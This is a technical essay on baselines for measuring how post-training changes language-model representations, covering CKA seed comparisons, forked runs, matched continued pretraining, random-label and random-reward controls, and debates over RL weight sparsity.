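Suppose a layer has a CKA of 0.80 between two pretraining seeds and 0.93 between a base model and its post-trained version (both figures invented). By this measure, changing the pretraining seed alters the layer more than post-training does, but that doesn't necessarily mean post-training changed the layer little.

The comparison favours the conclusion that a stage changed the model little, because the stage starts from a CKA of 1, whereas the two pretrained models never shared any weights. To lower the score to 0.80, the stage would have to move the model as far from its starting point as two complete pretraining runs end up from each other. Post-training usually involves much less training than that, so almost any stage will appear to have changed the model little, whatever the model learned. The RL stage that Runwal and colleagues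 studied would almost certainly count as "little changed" by this standard, despite the large gain in mathematics.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If the base and post-trained models are further apart than two models trained from independent seeds, the stage has changed the layer's main geometry more than retraining from scratch would have. The distance between independent seeds is therefore a useful threshold for very large changes. Narrow fine-tuning may sometimes reach this threshold. Phang and colleagues found that fine-tuning ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on a single language task made its later layers highly dissimilar to every layer of the original model, although they had no independently pretrained ALBERT to compare with.

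A reasonable defence of the seed comparison is that models from different seeds perform about equally well, so the distance between them shows how much two networks can differ internally without either being worse. Ding and colleagues found that the accuracy of a classifier trained on BERT's activations depended strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed. If a training stage moves the model less than the distance between seeds, a change of that size need not affect performance.

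A difference of this size may or may not be harmless. In the deletion experiment, a new seed and the removal of 97 percent of the components produced about the same CKA distance. But the removal lowered the accuracy of the classifier applied to the layer by 17 percentage points, while the new seed had little effect on it.

Whether models perform equally well also depends on the test. Ding and colleagues used 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the seed differed between runs. All the models did about equally well on ordinary examples from the MNLI dataset, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent on trick questions, where the two sentences share their words but the second doesn't follow from the first.

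Models that scored further below the best model on the trick questions also tended to have activations that differed more from that model's, even though Ding and colleagues recorded the activations on ordinary examples. The rank correlation, averaged over layers, was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for PWCCA. Some of the difference in activations between seeds therefore goes along with differences in behaviour, so not all of it is harmless noise.

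Another problem is that performance depends on the whole network, whose later parts have adapted to its earlier ones. Ren and colleagues demonstrated this by mapping the last-layer activations of one fine-tuned BERT into the space of another and feeding them to the second model's classifier. With a linear map, average accuracy on MNLI was 37 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among three answers. With their invertible network as the map, it was 76 percent. Both models could do the task with their own activations, so a difference that is harmless between two separately trained networks could greatly reduce performance if it arose inside one of them.

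### What forked runs measure

Forked runs repeat a training stage several times from the same base model, changing only the seed. Comparing the resulting models with each other, as well as with the base, can show how much of the stage's effect is due to chance.

The two distances need some care, because they don't contain the same amount of noise. If we scale the two tables of likeness behind CKA to length 1, then 1 − CKA is exactly half the squared distance between them. Now suppose that every run of the stage shifts the base model's table by a common amount $m$, plus a random part that depends on the seed and averages to zero. The distance from the base model to a post-trained model contains the common shift and one random part. Between two forked runs the common shift cancels, but there are two random parts. It follows that

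$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2 = D_{\text{stage}}-\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{fork}}$$

where $D_{\text{stage}}$ is the average of 1 − CKA between the base model and the post-trained models, and $D_{\text{fork}}$ is the average between pairs of forked runs.

For a stage that leaves CKA at 0.93, this gives (with invented scores):

| CKA between forked runs | Change common to all runs | Share of the stage's total change |
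|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.065 | 93% |
| 0.93 | 0.035 | 50% |
| 0.86 | 0 | 0% |

In the middle row, the stage has moved the model no further than two forked runs differ from each other, yet half of its change would recur in every run. The plain excess change subtracts the whole fork distance, so it would give zero and hide this. We can conclude that the change is pure scatter only if the forked runs are about twice as far from each other as from the base model.

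The changes that forked runs share include any that further training of any kind would have caused. Comparing forked runs can therefore show that a change is reproducible, but not that the stage's particular data or rewards caused it.

### Evidence from forked runs

In an early example, Phang and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT twice on the same task with different random restarts. The later layers' activations were similar between the two runs but highly dissimilar to the original model's. Going by the formula, most of the change must have been common to both runs. The paper attributes the agreement to the shared pretrained weights, but the choice of token probably contributed too. Two models that give the same answers are likely to sort the examples in much the same way at the token that feeds the classifier. The paper presents the scores as heat maps, so the exact size of the scatter is unclear.

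Kondapaneni and colleagues fine-tuned two image models, pretrained by different methods (DINO and MAE), on bird photographs. Two DINO runs that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had an average concept similarity of 0.89. The average similarity between DINO and MAE was 0.80 with either seed.

The pretraining method therefore made more difference than the fine-tuning seed. How much more is hard to judge, because even a model's own activations don't predict its concepts perfectly, so the top of the scale is below 1. If the top were 1, the distance between seeds (0.11) would be more than half the distance between methods (0.20). With a lower top, the share would be smaller. There was also only one pair of forked DINO runs, so 0.89 is a single observation of the noise and doesn't show how much it varies.

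A set of models that varies both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed could provide both baselines. Ding and colleagues built one by taking 10 BERT models pretrained with different seeds and fine-tuning each with 10 seeds, which makes 100 models. Of the 4,950 pairs, 450 share a pretrained checkpoint (the forked baseline) and 4,500 don't (the independent-seed baseline). Comparing the average distance in the two groups would show how much larger the independent-seed baseline is.

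Ding and colleagues used the collection to test whether distances between activations predict differences in accuracy on two sets of difficult examples. The distances were mostly poor predictors, with average rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.24, well below those for the 100 models forked from a single checkpoint. The researchers suggest this could be because accuracy varied less in this collection, or because pretraining and fine-tuning variation are hard to account for together. If the second explanation is right, mixing pairs that share a pretrained checkpoint with pairs that don't could obscure a signal that would be visible among forked runs alone. The collection's 100 models are also not 100 independent samples, because models with the same pretrained checkpoint resemble one another.

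### A noise floor for accuracy

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) show how much forked runs of current post-training can vary. They fine-tuned several large language models to reason in Greek, and for weeks they interpreted small differences in accuracy between versions of their data and recipe. Then they trained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the small matrices that this kind of fine-tuning adds to the network.

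The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question Greek test. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe that the researchers had measured, so they treated it as their noise floor and dropped five conclusions they had already written down. The usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of questions, was ±3.4 points. They estimated the variation from training at roughly twice that.

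The factor of two is uncertain. The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Two of the runs scored nearly the same and the third scored far lower, so this recipe may occasionally fail rather than produce scores that vary evenly around an average. A researcher with only the two higher-scoring runs would have estimated the noise at 0.2 points.

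This result concerns accuracy, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos didn't compare activations. The figure can't be used for activations, because each quantity they measured had a different noise floor. Across the same three runs, the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 percent, while the typical length of the written reasoning only varied from 132 to 152 words and the reasoning was always in Greek. A study of CKA would therefore have to compute CKA between the forked runs, separately for every layer it reports. A study of features would also have to allow for the seed of the sparse autoencoder.

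### Comparing forked runs by their weights

Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning very possibly leads models to different local minima, meaning separate solutions with higher loss between them. Distances between activations can't settle this, but forked runs allow a direct test. If two runs end with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, one builds the mixed networks

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_1+\alpha\,\theta_2,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

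and measures the loss of each. If the loss stays about as low along the whole line as at its ends, the runs are linearly connected, and the seed has only moved the model around within one region of good solutions. If the loss rises clearly in between, the seed has sent the two runs to separate solutions.

The test is of little use for runs with independent seeds. Their neurons come in unrelated orders, so averaging their weights usually produces a network that performs poorly. Forked runs start with their neurons matched, but even for them the test measures only the loss. Two linearly connected runs can still have different activations, because many changes to a network's internals barely affect its loss.

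## Continued pretraining on the same number of tokens

Forked runs leave open whether any other further training would have changed the model just as much. To find out, researchers can train a second copy of the base model on ordinary pretraining text for as long as the stage lasted. This is matched continued pretraining, and the excess change is the difference between the two distances from the base model:

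$$\text{excess change}=d(\text{base},\text{post-trained})-d(\text{base},\text{continued})$$

Here $d$ can be any measure of change, such as 1 − CKA or the share of latents lost. With 1 − CKA, each distance includes seed noise once, so the noise cancels if both kinds of training are equally noisy.

### Two changes of the same size

An excess change of zero means only that the two changes are equally large. Further pretraining might alter how the model represents web text while RL alters how it represents mathematics, and each could lower CKA by 0.07.

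A third distance, between the post-trained and the continued model, can tell these cases apart. Since 1 − CKA is half a squared distance, the three models form a triangle, and the cosine rule gives the angle $\phi$ between the two changes:

$$\cos\phi=\frac{d_{\text{post}}+d_{\text{cont}}-d_{\text{between}}}{2\sqrt{d_{\text{post}}\,d_{\text{cont}}}}$$

In these invented cases, both models are at a distance of 0.07 from the base, so the excess change is always zero:

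| Distance between the two trained models | Cosine | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Both kinds of training made the same change |
| 0.07 | 0.5 | The changes partly agree |
| 0.14 | 0 | The changes have nothing in common |

Seed noise lowers a positive cosine because it makes both changes larger without making them more similar. A low cosine is therefore convincing only if, for each kind of training, forked runs produce very similar changes.

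### 170 million tokens or 6 billion

"The same amount of training" can mean several things, and *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) tests two of them. Its method applies RL to ordinary documents by having the model write a short line of reasoning before it predicts the next token. The reward is the rise in the correct token's probability compared with a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't reason first.

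In this comparison, RLP used 170 million input tokens. Generating the reasoning takes far more computation than reading the documents, since the standard setting samples 16 attempts of up to 2,048 tokens each. With the same computation, ordinary pretraining would cover about 6 billion tokens, 35 times as many. The researchers trained one control on the same number of tokens as RLP and another with the same amount of computation, using the same collection of reasoning texts for all three.

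| Further training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average score | Gain over base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | – |
| Next-token prediction, 170 million tokens (same input) | 35.0 | 0.8 |
| Next-token prediction, 6 billion tokens (same compute) | 38.0 | 3.9 |
| RLP, 170 million tokens | 43.4 | 9.2 |

RLP's advantage is 8.4 points with the token match and 5.3 with the compute match. Both results support the method, but they measure accuracy on mathematics and science questions, not change inside the model. With CKA, the choice of match could reverse the conclusion. The compute-matched control, trained on 6 billion tokens, would probably move the activations much further than the token-matched one, so the same stage could have a positive excess change relative to the token-matched control and a negative one relative to the compute-matched control.

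### Steps, learning rates and test texts

The number of tokens is the number of optimiser steps (updates to the weights) times the batch size in tokens, so a control that matches both tokens and steps must also match the batch size. RLP took 200 steps to process its 170 million tokens. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) used batches of about 3.1 million tokens. At that size, a control with 170 million tokens would take about 55 steps, and one with 200 steps would need about 620 million tokens.

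The learning rate probably matters even more. Most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients. A typical step therefore moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less, however large the gradient is. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports RL experiments with 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003, which gives a ceiling of 0.0012. The 10-billion-token runs of Touchent and de la Clergerie took about 3,200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002, for a ceiling of about 0.64.

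A control at a normal pretraining rate could therefore move the weights hundreds of times further than RL does, and almost any RL stage would have a negative excess change. Raising RL's learning rate isn't an option, because Miahi and Belilovsky found that training became unstable above about 0.000005. Lowering the control's rate is possible, but the control then no longer resembles how developers would continue pretraining. Researchers should state whether they want to compare RL with training on other text at RL's small step size, which requires the low-rate control, or with more pretraining, which requires the normal-rate control.

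Pretraining usually ends with a very low learning rate, and raising it again (re-warming) can disturb the model regardless of the training text. Touchent and de la Clergerie therefore gave both of their branches the same schedule, with a warm-up over 100 million tokens, a constant rate, and then a decay to a tenth of the peak. They reset the schedule before the decay but kept the optimiser's running averages. If only one branch had been re-warmed, the effect of re-warming would have looked like an effect of the stage.

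Both distances need to be measured on the same texts. A mathematics stage may change activations mostly on mathematics, and a control trained on web pages may change them mostly on web pages, so the choice of text can affect which distance is larger. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) measured CKA on both web text and programming problems, and testing on more than one kind of text is sensible here too.

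### When the model writes its own training text

In RL, the number of training tokens isn't fixed in advance, because the model writes the answers. Runwal and colleagues found that base models gave answers with a median length of 124 tokens, compared with 2,196 after mid-training. The same RL recipe could therefore process about 18 times as many tokens when it starts from a mid-trained model instead of a base model.

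The model may also learn nothing from many of these tokens. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers earn the same reward, the reward doesn't change the weights. The token count therefore depends on whether one includes the questions, all the answers, or only the answers that affect the weights.

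Ordinary text also differs from RL's training text in more than the absence of a reward. The model finds its own answers fairly predictable, so web pages are likely to produce larger gradients. One could instead train the control on the model's own answers, without selecting any of them. But if $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$, the average update is zero:

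$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Only sampling noise remains, although Adam can still turn it into steps of a normal size. Such a control would measure how far noise alone carries the model, which is a different question from what more pretraining would do. (Random rewards, covered in the next section, are a related control.)

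### Does RL leave most weights unchanged?

A dispute about RL shows why these details matter. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after RL, counting a weight as unchanged if it differed by at most 0.00001. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were unchanged after RL, compared with only 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

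They attribute this mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. In support, they report that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers left about 91 percent of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only 7 or 8 percent. But much of the evidence comes from public checkpoints, whose training settings aren't always known, so the learning rate may have differed as well as the text.

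Rounding is another possible explanation. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight must move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to a new value. At a learning rate of 0.000003, that takes about 20 steps in the same direction. Training software often keeps a more precise copy in which small steps add up, but the bfloat16 copy doesn't change until those steps carry the weight across a rounding boundary.

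Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of weights received a nonzero gradient at each RL step, yet about 99 percent of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. A weight that looks unchanged may therefore still have received a learning signal. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the same training in 32-bit precision gave identical performance and left almost no weights unchanged.

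Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also criticise the fixed threshold of 0.00001. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.001 are closer together than that, so a real change to a weight of that size can be counted as no change. Their test scales with the size of the weight and amounts to checking whether the stored values are identical. By this test, 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after RL and 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, so the gap remains under a better measurement. However, most of the apparent sparsity (the high share of unchanged weights) disappeared when they raised the learning rate in RL.

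Zhu and colleagues argue that precision is only part of the explanation, and that the pretrained model also steers RL's visible updates towards particular regions of its weight matrices. Five RL runs from one model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one matrix, the overlap between two runs (weights changed in both, divided by weights changed in either) was 0.58, compared with 0.43 for randomly placed changes. When they rotated a layer's weights without altering what the network computes, the overlap in that layer fell to the random level.

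The random baseline is probably too low, though, because it treats all weights in a matrix as equally likely to change. Small weights cross a rounding boundary more easily, and Zhu and colleagues found that RL changes small weights more often than chance would predict. Almost any two training runs that start from the same model and use a low learning rate should therefore overlap more than random sets do. The rotation doesn't rule this out, because it also changes which entries are small. A better baseline would be the overlap between an RL run and a continued-pretraining run with the same learning rate and precision.

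The same control would help explain the original finding. Suppose RL leaves 80 percent of the weights unchanged. If continued pretraining with the same optimiser, learning rate, number of steps and precision also leaves about 80 percent unchanged, the sparsity comes from small steps and rounding. If it leaves only 10 percent unchanged, something about RL's text or rewards is responsible.

The closest published experiment is a study of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher". In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained students either on the students' own text, as in RL, or on the teacher's. They ran every setting with three seeds, for 150 steps each, and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.000001.

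Between 85 and 90 percent of the weights were unchanged at a learning rate of 0.00001, and between 52 and 60 percent at 0.00005. Students that learned from the teacher's text had at least as many unchanged weights as matched students that learned from their own text. Training on another model's text, without any RL, can therefore produce the sparsity that Mukherjee and colleagues found after RL.

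This is strong evidence that the learning rate matters and that self-written text isn't required. It doesn't settle whether rewards have an additional effect, because the students learned from a teacher's probabilities. The teachers also came from the same model family, so their text may have been more familiar to the students than ordinary web pages. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that updates are much larger in supervised fine-tuning than in RL, and that removing part of the updates hurts performance more clearly in RL. The difference in size would be evidence against the learning rate being the whole explanation only if the two stages used comparable rates and numbers of steps.

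A control would also need to match the optimiser. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that RL with plain gradient descent leaves many more weights unchanged than RL with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The length of training matters too. In one run, Mukherjee and colleagues saw the share of unchanged weights fall gradually and level off near 80 percent, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports a decline as RL continues.

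Even a correct count of unchanged weights wouldn't show how much the activations changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL changes some weights in nearly every weight matrix, so a minority of changed weights can affect every layer.

### Controls for activations and features

Few studies seem to have applied this control to a model's internals. The clearest example is Touchent and de la Clergerie's work on encoders, models that turn a text into vectors instead of continuing it. They trained two branches of the same model on identical biomedical text with the same compute. The control branch filled in hidden words throughout, as in the model's original pretraining. The other branch predicted the next word for most of the training and then returned to filling in hidden words.

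The distance between the branches, measured directly as 1 − CKA, was about 0.565. Two control runs that used the same data in the same order, but different seeds, were 0.497 apart. Without this control, the change of task would appear to have had a large effect. Both distances include seed noise from two runs, so if the branches are equally noisy, the difference of 0.068 estimates the effect of the change of task.

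The overall figure doesn't show how much the layers differed. In the first eight of the model's 22 layers, the distance between the branches was more than nine times the distance between seeds. To test whether this mattered, the researchers froze those layers during the next-word phase. The branch lost its 2.8-point advantage over the control on French medical tasks. When they froze seven middle layers instead, the branch kept its advantage.

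This careful match equalized tokens and compute but not the number of predictions. Next-word prediction trains the model on every token, whereas the control had to predict only 30 percent of them in the main phase. Touchent and de la Clergerie consider this denser signal part of the explanation, so the difference isn't a flaw in their argument.

*Every Part Has Its Role* makes a comparison with the same form as excess change. It compares two sets of models with the base model using CKA: models post-trained on augmented text, and matched controls post-trained without the augmentation. Models whose augmentation came from a dictionary had a lower average CKA than their controls, though not for every part of speech. Because the controls were also post-trained, the difference measures the effect of the augmentation, not of post-training as a whole.

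Comparable controls for sparse autoencoders or circuits (groups of components that together perform a task) are hard to find. Without such a control, a finding that RL preserves more features than supervised fine-tuning could result as easily from RL's smaller steps as from its rewards.

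## Fine-tuning on random labels and random rewards

A random-label control keeps the training inputs, the optimiser and the number of steps, but removes what the labels teach. Researchers take the base model, give every input a label drawn at random, and fine-tune as usual. Nothing that then changes inside the model can come from a real relation between inputs and labels. (Matching the amount of training raises the same issues as it does for continued pretraining.)

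Random-label fine-tuning trains a new model, which may end up far from the base, whereas in the permutation null a researcher shuffles the rows of an activation matrix after training, without changing any weights.

Researchers can give each input one random label for the whole of training or draw a new one every time the input comes up. If the labels are fixed, a large enough network can memorise the pairs. If they are redrawn, there is nothing to memorise, and the best strategy is to assign each label a probability equal to its frequency.

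Many language models learn from written answers instead of class labels. For these models, the nearest equivalent to random labels is to swap the answers between prompts. Swapping removes only the match between prompt and answer. The answers remain fluent text in the style of the dataset, so the model can still learn that style.

### Random labels in a small image network

Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) used random labels in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* because they found a CKA score hard to interpret by itself. They trained a small network, with four convolutional blocks of 64 filters each and one output layer, on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). They repeated every run with five seeds and measured CKA for each layer.

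They also varied how random the labels were. If the $D$ classes have the numbers 0 to $D-1$, an image of class $y$ receives the label

$$y_d=(y+Y)\bmod D$$

where $Y$ is a random whole number from 0 to $d$, each equally likely. With ten classes and $d=2$, images of class 3 receive the labels 3, 4 and 5 equally often. At $d=0$ the labels are the true ones, and at $d=9$ they are completely random. If the classes are equally common, a label carries $\log_2(10/(d+1))$ bits of information about the class, which is 3.3 bits at $d=0$, 1 bit at $d=4$ and none at $d=9$.

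When the network started from random weights, more random labels led to less change, especially in the early layers. Given enough time, it still fitted the random training labels almost as well as true ones. Goerttler and Obermayer conclude that memorisation takes place mainly in the last layer, while learning real structure in the data also involves the earlier ones. With only a few randomly labelled images, almost all the change was in the last layer, but with more images it spread to earlier layers. A random-label control should therefore match the training stage it is compared with in both the number of different examples and the number of steps.

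The pattern reversed when they started from a network pretrained on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 images it had not been trained on, and it changed more when more of the labels were random. They also tried SVHN images and "shifted" labels, where every class number moves up by the same amount.

| Fine-tuning data | Change in the early layers | Result is closer to |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | Hardly any | The pretrained network |
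| CIFAR-10, shifted labels | Some | The pretrained network |
| SVHN, true labels | Some | The pretrained network |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | By far the most | The random starting weights |

After fine-tuning on random labels, the activations were more similar to those of the untrained network than to those of the pretrained one. Goerttler and Obermayer describe this as unlearning, in which the network discards learned structure that doesn't help it memorise.

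That reading is plausible, but a high CKA with the untrained network need not mean that the network returned to its own starting point. Random layers preserve much of the geometry of the raw images. If random labels merely broke up the clusters that pretraining had formed, the remaining geometry might resemble that of any untrained network. Comparing the fine-tuned network with a different random initialization would help distinguish these explanations. If the similarity were just as high, the network would have lost its class structure without returning to its own initialization.

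The size of the training signal is another possible explanation. Suppose the pretrained network gives the true class a probability of 90 percent and divides the remaining 10 percent equally among the other nine classes. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the assigned label) is 0.11 on true labels and 4.06 on random ones. The researchers used stochastic gradient descent, whose steps grow with the gradient, so random labels would cause much larger weight updates from the first step.

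A high initial loss is not enough to produce the large change in the early layers seen with random labels. Shifted labels are all wrong at first, so in the same example the loss starts even higher, at 4.50, yet the early layers changed much less. Part of the difference may come from how long the loss stays high. The network can fit shifted labels by reordering its outputs, after which the loss falls quickly, whereas random labels keep the loss high for a long time.

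This is early evidence from a very small network, and the paper plots its CKA values without listing them. Still, it shows that the same control can give a low or a high baseline, depending on whether the model has already learned something. Post-training starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, so the second experiment is more relevant.

### Language models in the ReSi benchmark

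In 2018, Morcos and colleagues, who also introduced PWCCA, reported that image networks trained on true labels ended up more similar to one another than networks that had memorised random labels did.

The ReSi benchmark extends the idea to language models and uses it to test similarity measures. Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2 (a text-generating model with 1.7 billion parameters) on the sentence-pair task MNLI and on SST2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They randomised between 0 and 100 percent of the labels and trained five models at each level. They then kept only the groups that behaved differently, which were those at 0, 75 and 100 percent for BERT and ALBERT, and at 0 and 100 percent for SmolLM2.

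To score a measure, the benchmark ranks all pairs of models by similarity and computes the area under the precision-recall curve. This is 1 if every pair from the same group ranks above every mixed pair. The score for random ranking is roughly the share of pairs that come from the same group. With three groups of five, that is 30 of 105 pairs, or 0.29, and with two groups it is 20 of 45, or 0.44. (These chance levels are calculated here from the design.)

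The results below are for the last layer, using the token that feeds the classifier or, in SmolLM2, the final prompt token. A dash means the measure failed numerically.

| Measure | BERT, MNLI | BERT, SST2 | ALBERT, MNLI | ALBERT, SST2 | SmolLM2, MNLI | SmolLM2, SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
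| PWCCA | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.50 | – | 1.00 | – |
| Concentricity difference | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distance-table difference | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| *Chance* | *0.29* | *0.29* | *0.29* | *0.29* | *0.44* | *0.44* |

Nearly every measure separated the two SmolLM2 groups on MNLI, but none separated the groups perfectly for all three architectures. CKA was well above chance everywhere but far from perfect on BERT and ALBERT. Aligned cosine similarity, which rotates one model's activations onto the other's and then compares them text by text, scored 0.99 or 1.00 on BERT but only about 0.7 on ALBERT.

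The last two measures in the table use information that CKA discards. The concentricity measure compares two models by the average cosine between each text's activation and the mean activation. The distance-table difference compares the plain distances between texts in the two models, so it depends on the overall size of the activations. On BERT and ALBERT, some of the clearest effects of random-label training were in properties that CKA cannot detect. A researcher who uses only CKA may therefore underestimate how much a random-label control differs from the real stage.

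But a low score in this test doesn't prove that a measure is insensitive. If memorising networks differ widely from one another, as Morcos and colleagues found for images, two models from the random-label group can be quite dissimilar. A measure that correctly detects this scores lower, because the test counts models in the same group as alike. The BERT models also started from different pretraining seeds, which adds variation within each group, while the ALBERT models all started from one pretrained checkpoint, and the SmolLM2 models from another.

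These models are less suitable as a null baseline for a training stage because a randomised example receives one of five new labels, whereas SST2 has only two real labels and MNLI has three. The groups therefore differ in the number of classes as well as in whether the labels make sense. Shuffling the existing labels among the examples would keep the number of classes the same.

SmolLM2 also trained for only 500 steps of 16 examples, or 8,000 in all. Both datasets are much larger, so the model probably saw few examples more than once and had little chance to memorise them. The groups may differ mainly because one learned the task and the other learned to guess among five meaningless labels.

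The benchmark compares fine-tuned models only with each other, so it cannot show whether random labels move a language model further from the pretrained model than true labels do. Goerttler and Obermayer measured that distance, but only in their small image network.

### "Less change than with random labels"

Fine-tuning on random labels removes structure from the training data, but the model still changes. It is an unusual baseline because real fine-tuning can easily change the model less. Suppose CKA with the base model is 0.93 after the real stage and 0.75 after random-label fine-tuning (both figures invented). The excess change is 0.07 − 0.25 = −0.18. Against the continued-pretraining baseline in the first section, the same real-stage CKA of 0.93 gave an excess change of +0.065.

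The negative result shows that learning the real labels changed this layer less than memorising arbitrary ones did, probably because the model could reuse what it already knew. A stage that teaches a new skill might well give the same result, so a negative result doesn't show that this stage changed little. It is fair to conclude that the model's existing features were useful for the task, but concluding that they are nearly intact would require a different baseline.

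A positive excess change is more informative. If true labels move a layer further than random labels do, fitting the same number of examples for the same number of steps can't account for the whole change. The image network showed this pattern when it started from random weights, and true labels changed its early layers most.

Comparing the sizes of the two changes also ignores their direction. Both kinds of fine-tuning use the same inputs and may adapt the model to the subject matter or to a new output layer. The cosine rule from the previous section can show how much of the change they share. It works best with several control runs, each with its own random labels. The change common to all these runs can't depend on any particular assignment of labels, and the formula for forked runs estimates its size. If the change from real fine-tuning points mostly in that common direction, the labels'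 meaning probably contributed little to it, even if the random-label runs changed the model much more in total.

### Random rewards in reinforcement learning

RL has no labels to shuffle, but researchers can replace the checker's reward with a random one. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines this reward as 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of the question and the answer. Everything else stays the same, including the prompts, the algorithm and the use of answers sampled from the model.

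In theory, a model should learn nothing from this. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty reward checkers and summarise a checker's quality as

$$J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts and $\rho^{-}$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The average learning signal shrinks in proportion to $J$. For a coin toss both rates are 0.5, so $J=0$, and the prediction is aimless drift. Some experiments agree. In one that they report, flipping the rewards on 40 percent of the questions still let Qwen2.5-7B reach 72.0 percent on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. At 50 percent, there was no learning.

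By contrast, Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, thus produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Chen and colleagues note that several other model families showed no similarly large gains.

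### Explanations for the gains

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which in GRPO limits how far a token's probability can rise in one update. The limit is proportional to the current probability, so with a limit of 20 percent, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6 but a token at 0.01 only to 0.012. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen may include good mathematical habits.

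Chen and colleagues dispute this. They derive bounds on the effect of clipping and argue that it provides no meaningful learning signal. Clipping makes the model's answers more predictable, but they find that this alone doesn't guarantee better answers. Their explanation is that random rewards do less harm to a more accurate model because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They also report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families. However, they cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute such gains to algorithmic details and flawed evaluation and found that random rewards sometimes made models worse.

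Another explanation is contamination. If Qwen saw the test problems in pretraining, RL might only make it better at recalling the answers. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with "spurious" rewards, their term for random rewards, rewards for format alone and rewards for wrong answers. Their findings may therefore not all apply to random rewards.

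They copied activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy came with them. The recovered accuracy stayed high up to layers 18–20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no such pattern. They then reset part of the trained model's weights to their old values and tested it on questions that the base model had failed and the trained model solved:

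| Weights reset to the base model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 88% |
| MLP blocks in layers 18–20 | 86% | 72% |
| MLP blocks in layers 21–22 | 92% | 78% |

An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. On LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues treat as free of contamination, accuracy stayed at 70 percent no matter what they reset. They conclude that layers 18–20 trigger the recall of memorised answers.

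The contrast between contaminated and clean questions supports the recall explanation, but the case for these particular layers is weaker. The first reset covers three layers and the second covers two. Accuracy falls by 4 and 3 points per layer on MATH-500, and by 5.3 and 5 points on MinervaMath. The average loss from resetting any three layers would be a fairer baseline. The base model also scores 78 percent on the MATH-500 questions selected because it had supposedly failed them, so chance in sampling its answers probably affected the selection. The evidence is clearer for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where resetting layers 18–20 cut accuracy from 39.5 to 2.6 percent, though on only 38 questions.

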